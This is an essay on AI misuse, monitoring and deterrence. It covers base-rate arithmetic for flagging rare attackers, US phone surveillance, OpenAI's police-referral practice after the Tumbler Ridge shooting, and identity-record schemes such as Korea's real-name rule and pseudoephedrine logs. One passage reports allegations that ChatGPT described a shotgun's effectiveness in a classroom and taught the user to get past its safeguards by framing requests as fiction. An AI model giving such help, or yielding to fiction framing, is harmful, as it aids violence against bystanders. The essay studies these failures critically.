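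Careful reporting seems to help. KIberblick also runs a small AI search for flaws, in which someone checks each finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. By the site's own account, maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. The projects may not be comparable, but this suggests that maintainers will act on good reports if they don't get too many.

Few attackers seem to have used the flaws so far. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of attacks on only two. That is reassuring about the published flaws, but it is weak evidence about those not yet repaired. VulnCheck also sells information about security flaws, so it has an interest in how people judge a rival source.

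Defenders have kept up in finding flaws but fallen behind in fixing them. Past lags suggested that attackers would have open-weight versions of April's best models by November. By then, maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and many users would not yet have installed them. The head start was useful, but too few people were doing the repairs to finish in time. More money for maintainers would address this directly, without requiring anyone to identify the attackers.

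### Dangers with no affordable defence

There may be no defence against some dangers. No building code can protect a city from nuclear weapons that anyone could make, and an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. If defence is impossible, waiting for the power to spread and then adapting to it would be a disaster.

Toner accepts much of this. She writes that her approach might fail if AI advances very quickly, several new threats arrive together, or the defences are too hard to build. But she replies that permanent containment would probably fail too, because the ability will keep getting cheaper. That is a good answer for AI models, whose costs do fall this way, but a weaker one for a weapon that depends on a scarce material, since the price of plutonium hasn't collapsed.

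Narayanan and Kapoor object to extraordinary measures partly because such measures restrict people on the basis of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. This caution is sensible for most technologies, but the objection is much weaker if the first demonstration could kill a billion people, because a society can't wait for that to happen before it acts.

For pandemics, defenders have a better reply, because an incomplete defence can still be valuable. Masks, early detection and faster vaccines might not stop an outbreak, but they could reduce deaths. If they cut the number of people each attacker could kill from 100 million to 10 million, a surveillance system could miss ten times as many attackers before deaths reached the same total.

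No such defence is available against easy nukes, so the case for stronger defences fails there. The case for anonymity also has limits in biology. Toner's own list of defences includes screening who can get key services and materials, such as made-to-order DNA, and suppliers can't screen customers without knowing who they are.

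## Can monitoring find a rare attacker in time?

If a danger has no affordable defence and no barrier keeps people away from it, someone has to stop each attacker during the preparation. This can work only if the preparation meets all three of Bostrom's conditions: it takes long enough, other people can see it, and it looks different from innocent behaviour. Even with months of visible preparation, the police can't pick out an attacker if thousands of innocent people do the same things, and they can't act in time if a clear warning comes only ten minutes before the attack.

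### Bombs, pathogens and break-ins

Police have a fair chance of catching someone who is making an ordinary home-made bomb, because the maker usually needs days or weeks and has to get chemicals in amounts that few households use. Their chances would be much worse with easy nukes. In Bostrom's most extreme version, someone makes a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. A camera in the kitchen might catch this, but nobody outside the house would notice anything. In his milder case, five people need a year, which gives the police more time. Unlike a lone bomber, the five also have to find each other and talk, and any of them might lose their nerve and report the others.

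Making a pathogen probably takes weeks or months, but the work happens indoors, with equipment that universities and hospitals also use. On camera, growing a dangerous microbe looks much like growing a harmless one. The most distinctive step may be ordering a sample or a piece of DNA, which is why screening by suppliers is attractive. Once the pathogen is released, it is too late to intercept it, and infected people may feel well for days while they spread the disease.

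Even a clumsy attempt can go unrecognised. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later attacked the city's underground, sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities didn't recognise the attack at the time. The spraying harmed nobody, largely because the cult had grown a strain used for animal vaccines.

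A break-in to a computer network has two stages. In the first, the attacker finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it, as defenders also do. A company that hosts the attacker's AI model can watch this stage, but nobody can if the model is open-weight and runs on a private computer. In the second, the attacker enters the network and usually has to move from the first computer to more valuable ones. The victim can observe this stage and may still interrupt it. Interception is therefore more promising in the second stage, provided that the defenders react faster than the intruder moves.

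### A million false alarms

Rare attackers are hard to find even when their preparations are visible. Suppose a company monitors a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. That is one in a million, the same as Bostrom's guess for the undeterrable minority. The company's classifier catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else:

true alerts = 1,000 × 99% = 990

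false alerts = 999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000

The classifier correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent users, but only about one alert in a thousand concerns a real attacker. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million.

Suppose a second reviewer looks at every alert and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

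| | After the classifier | After the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 990 | About 940 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| Attackers missed so far | 10 | About 60 |

The second review makes the list far more useful, because about one person in twelve on it is now an attacker. But it also raises the number of missed attackers from 10 to about 60.

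This calculation assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged cases as on any others. But the innocent people whom the classifier flags are the ones who most resemble attackers, such as crime novelists and teenagers who make violent jokes. A reviewer who reads the same messages may make the same mistake. If the reviewer wrongly keeps 10 per cent of the false alerts instead of 1 per cent, 100,000 innocent people stay on the list, or more than a hundred for each attacker. Checking other evidence, such as whether the person has recently bought a gun, would help more than rereading the messages.

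The number of reviewers needed depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags users. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of users over a year, and each review takes ten minutes, about 93 full-time reviewers could handle the alerts. If it wrongly flags that many people every day, the company would need about 34,000.

Mass surveillance may still work despite arithmetic like this, which critics often present as proof that it can't. If the police spent 40 hours on each of the 10,940 people who remain on the list, it would take about 240 officers a year. Many governments would accept that in return for stopping 940 massacres, even after allowing for the harm to people wrongly flagged. The 60 missed attackers are a more serious problem. A society could survive 60 more mass shootings, terrible as they would be, but it might not survive 60 people with a pathogen that can kill billions. An attack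 prepared in an afternoon would also leave too little time for 40 hours of police work.

### What US phone surveillance found

The United States has tried mass surveillance against terrorists, and an official body has examined the results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then looked at its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further.

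The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that following contacts three steps out from a single suspect brings in more than 420,000 phone numbers if each number has 75 new contacts.

In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. It also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect. He had sent money to al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, but wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

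Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. They saw some value in a search that finds nothing, because it can reassure investigators that a plot abroad has no American branch. This benefit is real but modest for a database of this size.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those within two steps of a suspect. The NSA shut this narrower version down in 2019, after problems with the accuracy and legality of the data it received. In February 2020 the board published its findings on the narrower version, which had cost $100 million in four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open an investigation.

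The main reason for this poor record is that the phone data added little. The FBI could already get a known suspect's phone records in other ways, and the searches would have missed a plotter who never phoned anyone connected with a suspect. False alarms don't fully explain the poor record, since every search began with a suspect.

The board took a much more favourable view of another NSA programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In this programme, the NSA collects the messages of selected foreigners outside the United States with the help of American communications companies. It had about 89,000 targets in 2013. The board reviewed cases in which the programme had helped and reported in July 2014 that, in about 30 of them, it had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots.

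One case was a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an email address that it had linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi wrote to it from the United States, urgently asking for help with an explosive mixture. Zazi had been buying large amounts of hydrogen peroxide from beauty suppliers in Colorado. The purchases could have been innocent, but the email was much harder to explain.

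The share of alarms that are false depends on who is being monitored. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 per cent of those 89,000 people were plotting an attack. The classifier from the earlier example would flag 881 plotters and 88 innocent people. That is about ten correct alarms for every false one, compared with a thousand false alarms for every correct one when the same classifier was applied to a billion strangers.

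This evidence is limited because the government supplied the success stories, and outsiders can't check most of them. The two programmes also differed in more than their choice of targets. Section 702 gives analysts the content of messages, while the phone programme gave them only a list of calls. A programme that starts with known suspects also can't find an attacker who has no connection to any of them.

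### What AI companies have caught

An AI company may see plans that a lone attacker would never email to al-Qaeda. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts that may be breaking the rules. Trained staff then review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police.

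Monitoring of this kind has caught plenty of organised misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (February 2026) listed accounts that OpenAI had banned, including some linked to Chinese law enforcement and others to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Criminals had also posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the report behind that story, describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less foreign-sounding.

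These operations are easier to find than a lone attacker, because they have to contact many victims or readers and repeat similar actions. If the company misses the first hundred messages, it can still catch the next hundred, but it may get only one chance to catch someone who plans a single massacre.

Monitoring can also catch hackers, though not always before they do damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and warned the victims, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. Detecting espionage late is still useful. Anthropic now requires its verified cyber users to let it retain their data, partly to detect bad actors among them.

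Material that is already illegal is the easiest to detect. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Software can detect known illegal images by comparing uploads with their digital fingerprints, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next.

By contrast, OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to the police from July to September 2026, about two a day. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that there is no baseline to compare the number with. OpenAI linked to two news stories about referrals that had made a difference, but these don't show how many of the people it referred were dangerous, or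 how many dangerous people it never referred.

At that rate, OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year. The imaginary system with a billion users produced a list of almost 11,000. OpenAI seems much more selective, which probably spares many innocent people a police visit but also makes a real attacker more likely to be missed.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured.

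OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to Mother Jones (2026), its automated system had flagged extensive activity in June 2025 in which she described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. One of the lawsuits victims' families have since brought alleges that the system labelled the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

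The Republic reports that OpenAI would refer a user to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to somebody else. The company said it had found no planning that met this threshold here. Its employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

So the monitoring detected her with plenty of time to act. The failure was in deciding what the evidence meant, and the word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule made that harder than necessary. In June the attack was still eight months away, and she may not have chosen a date, so OpenAI could have applied its rule correctly and still kept quiet. A threshold like this suits an emergency call, but it excludes the early warnings that leave the most time to intervene.

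The ban stopped OpenAI from monitoring the account but did not end her use of ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after her name became public, as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, admitted in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

It is much harder to say whether a call to the police would have saved anyone. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* reports that police had previously seized guns from her because of concerns about her mental health, and that one of the weapons in the attack was untraced. If that is right, the RCMP could have combined OpenAI's warning with what it already knew, which might have prompted a search or a new assessment. But it also means the police had known for some time that she might be dangerous, and the attack still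 happened.

Other companies also held relevant information. The Reuters journalists Cheng and Jones found that she had built a game on the platform Roblox, visited only seven times, in which players shot people in a shopping mall. She had also written online about burning down her house while on drugs. Many harmless people play violent games or write alarming things about drugs. These records look much more alarming together, but somebody would have had to collect them from several companies and the police before anybody had charged her with planning an attack. Doing that routinely would require far broader surveillance than OpenAI's.

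The public still can't judge how clear the warning was. In September 2026 Mother Jones published details of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and explained how to get past its safeguards by presenting a request as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) repeats these claims as allegations. That same month British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). If the allegations are true, the technical control failed as well as the monitoring, because the model should have refused to give that help.

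### The rules that followed

In the months before the shooting, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user can now meet them without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that if the company found the account today, it would refer it to the police under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds for automated alerts.

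That is a sensible correction, but it is easy to write a rule that catches a case already known. It matters more how many other accounts the same rule would send to the police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP. A published count from that review would give outsiders some idea of the false-alarm rate. In April the minister said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

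The Canadian government has also proposed a law, Bill C-34, which Parliament hadn't passed by the end of September. It would require companies that offer chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for crises that involve violence or self-harm. The law firm BLG (2026) lists processes for notifying the police among the things the bill covers. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* adds that a new commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. A public body could then influence that threshold, which OpenAI had set for itself in 2025.

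British Columbia's attorney general also wants changes to the criminal law. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the new bill would be enough. The technology lawyer Michael Geist is wary of expanding police reporting at all. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist 2026) suggests by its title that he would rather make the companies explain what they do. The two approaches are compatible, and more transparency would help either way, because nobody can set a good reporting threshold without knowing what the present one catches.

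In October OpenAI announced further changes, which Bot Mutiny summarises. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The model will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This last change is a technical control that doesn't depend on recognising the attacker. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs it looks for and says it is still working out how to recognise them reliably. It plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027.

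### What cheaper reading can change

AI makes it affordable to read far more than human reviewers could. In the deanonymisation study by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent researched a stranger online for $1 to $4. At that price, a company could investigate all one million alerts from the earlier example for $1–4 million.

Low-cost review by models should also improve the results. OpenAI observes that one message may look harmless when a pattern over many conversations does not. A human reviewer with ten minutes can't read a year of someone's chats, but a model can, and it may find that a suspected attacker has been writing a thriller. The company could also make its classifier more sensitive, because extra alerts would cost so little to check. In the example, that could bring the number of attackers missed at the first stage below ten.

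The gains are smaller if the second reviewer is another AI model with similar training, since both may misread the same conversation. Attackers can also adapt by presenting their plans as fiction or spreading them over several accounts. A model can write a warning in seconds, but somebody still has to visit the people who remain on the list. The police have a limited number of officers and need a legal reason to search a house.

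Above all, a model can only read what somebody has written or recorded. An attacker who never mentions the plan to a chatbot leaves nothing for the company to find, and neither does one who uses an open-weight model at home. The number of attacks stopped depends on several things in turn:

attackers stopped = attackers × share who leave visible signs × share of those recognised × share the police stop in time

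Suppose half of the 1,000 attackers leave signs that the company can see, the reviewers recognise 95 per cent of those, and the police stop 80 per cent of the people reported to them. That would prevent 380 attacks. If the reviewers recognised every sign, the total would rise only to 400, and if the police also stopped everyone reported to them, it would reach 500. To find the other half, a government would need evidence from other sources, such as shop counters, laboratories or cameras in people's homes.

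## Does a record of who used it prevent misuse?

A log of buyers or users may deter some people from misuse and can help the police catch an offender before the next offence, but it can't stop someone who decides to act.

### When people hold back

The usual model treats a crime as a decision. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US Justice Department, describes deterrence as a theory in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. In the simplest version, a person refrains when:

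chance of being caught × penalty > gain

The chance of being caught has several parts, and a record improves only the second of them:

chance of being caught = chance that someone notices × chance of naming the right person × chance that the authorities act

Suppose a fraud would bring in $5,000 and the punishment would be as bad as losing $50,000. A calculating person would refrain if the chance of being caught were above 10 per cent. Suppose also that victims notice half of these frauds, and the police pursue a fifth of the culprits they can name. If the police can name one culprit in ten without a record, the chance of being caught is 1 per cent. If a good record lets them name nine in ten, the chance rises to 9 per cent, which is still too low to deter the fraud. With the same record, pursuing twice as many of the people they could name would raise the chance to 18 per cent, which is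 enough to deter it.

In this formula, a 50 per cent chance of one year in prison is as bad as a 5 per cent chance of ten years. Durlauf and Nagin hold the product constant to compare the effects of certainty and severity. In practice, people don't seem to treat the two as equal. Summarising a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, NIJ reports that the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. One reason, according to NIJ, is that criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. Nagin later narrowed the finding in *Deterrence*, saying that the certainty of being apprehended deters more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and adds that people's estimates of the risk often affect their behaviour, but not always.

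These findings offer some support for keeping records, because a record raises the chance of capture without changing the penalty. But most of the research is about ordinary crime, and the model fails for several kinds of people.

The threat of punishment means little to the minority who can't be deterred, or to anyone who expects to die. Even a perfect record of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT accounts could have helped only if the police had used it before the attack. Other attackers want to live but are beyond the reach of law enforcement. If the Chinese government sponsored the hackers who misused Claude, as Anthropic believed, those hackers had little reason to worry about an American arrest warrant.

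People who act on impulse don't weigh the risk of being caught. Others weigh it but underestimate it, because they don't know about the record or think they can evade it. Some may be able to evade it, if the account or phone is registered to somebody else.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted a comment. The rule followed several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed people's identities and viciously attacked them. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, also mentions celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments.

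Commenters gave the site their name and resident registration number, a national identity number, usually through a credit-rating agency, and could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity data until six months after the comment came down. Anyone found guilty of online libel faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $20,000 at the time. The rule made commenters traceable but didn't block abusive comments, so it tested the effect of traceability almost in isolation.

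It covered 35 websites at first. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every type of site, which brought the number to 153.

The early results were discouraging. The government had urged the two biggest portals, Naver and Daum, to start using the real-name system on 1 July 2007 as a trial. A few weeks later the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan, and Kim (2007), in *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System*, reported that abusive posts were flooding the portals, including some that called for the hostages' execution.

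The most favourable evidence comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, which compared a portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, with a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. A program counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions.

| Forum and type of post | 60 days before the rule | 60 days after |
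|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, swear words | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, slanderous expressions | 31.19% | 22.73% |
| Real names, swear words | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, slanderous expressions | 18.85% | 17.67% |

Both kinds of abuse fell by more than a quarter on the nickname forum, though they had risen there over the same months of the previous year. Swearing didn't fall on the real-name forum, where the rule didn't reduce anonymity. One would expect this pattern if traceability made people more careful.

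But when Cho and Kim followed individual users who had sworn before the rule, they found that occasional posters became less likely to swear again, while the most frequent posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting. Most large Korean sites had also been verifying new members before 2007, so many users were already traceable. The rule may have worked mainly by reminding them of this, an effect that could fade.

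Other assessments found little benefit. *Identifying the Problem* (2009) called the system "relatively ineffective" at reducing online libel, and Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korean regulator in which malicious comments fell by only 0.9 per cent. These results don't necessarily contradict Cho and Kim's, because a person can easily leave out swear words and still libel somebody.

A later study, Cho and Kwon's *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015), even found more abuse where the checks applied. It sampled 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when the rule was coming to an end and only five of them still verified commenters. Insults or swearing appeared in 18.1 per cent of the comments on those five sites and 11.5 per cent on the others. This doesn't show that the checks caused the abuse, because the sites chose whether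 to keep checking, and those that did may simply have had angrier readers.

The same study found less abuse from people who logged in through a social media account, which let other readers see their profile. Of their comments, 10.7 per cent were abusive, against 17 per cent for everybody else. These people had also chosen how to log in, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, it makes sense that someone would worry more about what friends might see today than about what a prosecutor might request next year. Naver later made each user's past comments public and verified identities, and Asia Business Daily reported the result in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. Naver had recently widened its automatic filter too, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Researchers at Chung-Ang University propose showing everyone a person's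 comments under one pseudonym, which would give people a reputation to protect without asking for their legal names.

### The theft and the court's decision

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean sites, in a country of about 50 million people. Associated Press' *SKorea* (2011) lists names, phone numbers, email addresses, passwords and national identity numbers among the stolen data, though Nate said it had encrypted the last two. By August the government was planning to scrap the real-name system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011).

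The rule wasn't solely to blame, since many sites had collected identity numbers before it existed, but it forced them to keep identity data for longer than they might have wanted. Such a theft also makes the records less reliable. The usual check relied on a name and a number, so anyone who obtained someone else's could post as them, and the record would then lead the police to the wrong person.

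The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023), an English translation of the ruling of 23 August 2012, explains why the judges unanimously struck the rule down. They accepted that its aim was legitimate and that identification was a suitable way to pursue it, but objected that the state had less intrusive options. Police could often trace an abusive poster through an internet address, websites could remove or temporarily block a comment, and victims could sue.

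The judges also thought the rule covered far too many people. It applied all year, to every topic, on most major websites, and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Sites had to keep a commenter's details for as long as the comment stayed online, even if that was forever. Foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number couldn't post. Korean users could avoid the rule by moving to foreign sites, or to social networks that it didn't cover. The regulator's own research contained no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.

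The court accepted that people could be traced, and its own alternative was to follow an internet address after an offence. It rejected a record of everybody, made in advance, because it achieved so little.

Korea still uses identity checks and penalties. In a 2022 case reported by Asia Business Daily, the justices voted five to four to uphold identity verification on message boards run by public bodies. A law that took effect in July 2026 allows punitive damages for unlawful content from YouTubers with more than 100,000 subscribers and from high-traffic TikTok accounts (Jung, 2026, *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*). The regulator has placed eight platforms under the law (Park, 2026, *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*). Deterrence is more plausible for these account holders than it was for angry commenters, because a YouTuber with a large audience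 is easy to find and has an income to lose.

### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also the main ingredient of most home-made methamphetamine in the United States. The other ingredients are household goods. American states have tried both recording who buys pseudoephedrine and making it hard to buy. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, compares the results.

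Police found more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and stores of equipment in 2004. That year Oklahoma began requiring pharmacies to keep pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make the drug, behind the counter, check buyers' photo ID and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed laws on retail sales by late 2005, and in 2006 a federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. By 2007 the number of sites found had fallen to about 7,000. So ID checks can help, at least when they enforce a limit on how much each person may buy.

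Then the cooks adapted. A new method needed only a plastic bottle and a smaller amount of medicine. For larger amounts, organisers recruited people, including students, elderly people and homeless people, to buy the legal maximum at several shops, a practice known as "smurfing". A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. By 2010 the number of incidents was above 15,000 again.

Many states replaced their paper logs with a shared electronic system that could refuse a sale on the spot. In 2011 it blocked the sale of about 480,000 boxes in 11 states, while customers bought about 16 million. The three states that had used electronic tracking longest saw no lasting improvement.

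| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

*Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) likewise reports that production continued despite the new laws on tracking sales.

In Tennessee, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months, and the system blocked the group once. But smurfing also works with genuine IDs. Each recruit makes a small, legal purchase that looks in the log like one made by someone with a cold, so the record does little to deter it.

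Police did find the logs useful for building cases once they had a suspect. But some officers in Indiana and Tennessee said that automatic blocking had made investigations harder. Under the older systems, a person who bought too much left evidence of an offence, which could justify a search warrant. Now the shop refuses the sale, so there is no offence to record.

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription. This is closer to a technical control, though it leaves a doctor to decide who should have the medicine. In Mississippi, incidents fell by 66 per cent from their peak to about 321 in 2011. In GAO's statistical model, Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of over 90 per cent after adjusting for other factors.

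The Oregon result is less certain than it sounds. Between 2005 and 2011, incidents also fell by 94 per cent in neighbouring Washington and by 76 per cent in California, neither of which had a prescription rule. Two earlier studies reached different conclusions from GAO's. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for several months in 2011, which probably reduced reporting everywhere. In Missouri, incidents rose by nearly 7 per cent statewide from 2010 to 2011 but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most communities had adopted local prescription rules. Overall, the evidence favours prescription rules over records of buyers, though probably by less than the 90 per cent figure suggests.

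Some of the buying moved to other states. People with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 purchases in states that used the shared tracking system, and police in Oregon found that the medicine in their remaining cases came from neighbouring states. Arkansas and Alabama later restricted sales to visitors. Methamphetamine remained easy to find in Oregon because Mexican traffickers brought it in. They already supplied about 80 per cent of the methamphetamine used in the United States. Closing home laboratories still prevented fires, burns and harm to children.

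The barrier was also harder on honest customers. Sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the missing units had presumably gone to illegal drug makers, but many people with colds must have gone without or bought something else.

### Drones and banknotes

Drone makers and regulators have moved from barriers against misuse towards records of who is flying. Most drones that owners must register in the United States now have to broadcast an identification number, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can look up the owner, much as with a car's number plate.

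For years, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, built no-fly limits into its drones that could, for example, prevent takeoff near an airport. In January 2025 it replaced these limits in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for following the rules and that broadcast identification gives the authorities a way to enforce them. Supporters of traceability have almost exactly this substitution in mind.

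A few days earlier, on 9 January, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The drone's pilot had wanted to see the fire damage and lost sight of the drone. Investigators found him and he pleaded guilty, but the plane was out of service when the city needed it. Punishment can't deter people who don't realise they are about to do something wrong. DJI's limits were still in place that day and didn't prevent the flight either, but a limit that covered the fire zone could have, even if the pilot never thought about the law.

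Neither measure does much to stop a skilled attacker, who can build a drone from parts and leave out both the transmitter and the limits. The change therefore mostly affects careless pilots and ordinary rule-breakers. It may be reasonable for them, since the built-in limits also grounded people who had permission to fly, but it would not be if a single careless flight could destroy a city.

Both measures are used against banknote forgery. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page. The dots help to trace a forger because they can reveal the printer's serial number and sometimes the date and time. Many copiers and some image-editing programs, including Photoshop, detect banknote designs and do not process them, which makes forging harder for anyone who uses that equipment.

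Amateur forgery grew anyway. Inkjet and laser printers accounted for less than 1 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in the mid-1990s and nearly 60 per cent in 2013. Good printers had become cheap, and inkjet printers generally don't add the dots. We can't tell from these figures how much forgery there would have been without the two measures, or which of them worked better. But the total recovered in 2013 was about $89 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the dollars in circulation. Watermarks, special paper and raised printing deserve much of the credit, because they make the banknote itself hard to copy properly on a home printer.

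The best-known case involving the dots was a leak rather than a forgery. In 2017 a news site published a scan of a secret NSA report, and the dots on it showed when it had been printed. Investigators relied mainly on the agency's own log, which showed that only six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the news site from her work computer. A record makes a culprit easy to find when it lists only six people, but this one hadn't deterred her from leaking the report.

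### Handgun licences

The best evidence for identifying users comes from handguns. Some US states require buyers to get a licence first, which typically means applying to the police, passing a background check and often giving fingerprints or taking a safety course. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt, Crifasi, Stuart and colleagues, 2020) estimates that after Connecticut introduced licences in 1995, gun homicides were 28 per cent lower than expected and gun suicides 33 per cent lower. It also estimates that after Missouri abolished its licences in 2007, gun homicides were 47 per cent higher than expected and gun suicides about 24 per cent higher.

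These estimates come from a few states, and other things changed over the same years. But adding the rule and removing it were followed by opposite changes, which makes coincidence less likely.

The record doesn't deserve credit for all this, because federal law already makes licensed gun dealers in every state keep a record of their buyers. A licence mainly adds vetting. The police look more closely at the applicant, and the process takes time and effort. A person who plans to die has no reason to fear that the gun will be traced, so if licences do prevent suicides, they must do it by turning people away or slowing them down. McCourt and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from background checks at the point of sale without a licence, so vetting seems to work only when it also takes buyers some time or effort.

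*Intervening in gun markets* (Ridgeway, Braga, Tita and colleagues, 2011) describes a Los Angeles experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of the record. The authorities sent a letter to randomly chosen new gun buyers, reminding them of the law and telling them that the state had a record of the purchase. All the buyers had passed the same checks, and the record existed for all of them. Those who got the letter were more than twice as likely to report a gun stolen later. Some may have become more conscientious, while others may have sold the gun illegally and wanted an excuse ready in case the police traced it. Either way, knowing that a record existed changed what people did, although the experiment doesn't show that it prevented any shootings.

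### Where records do some good

Records seem most useful when the harm from each offence is limited, people offend repeatedly and offenders have something to lose. Repetition helps because small risks add up. If each offence carries a 5 per cent chance of being traced, somebody who offends once will probably get away with it, but somebody who offends 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of being traced at least once:

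1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

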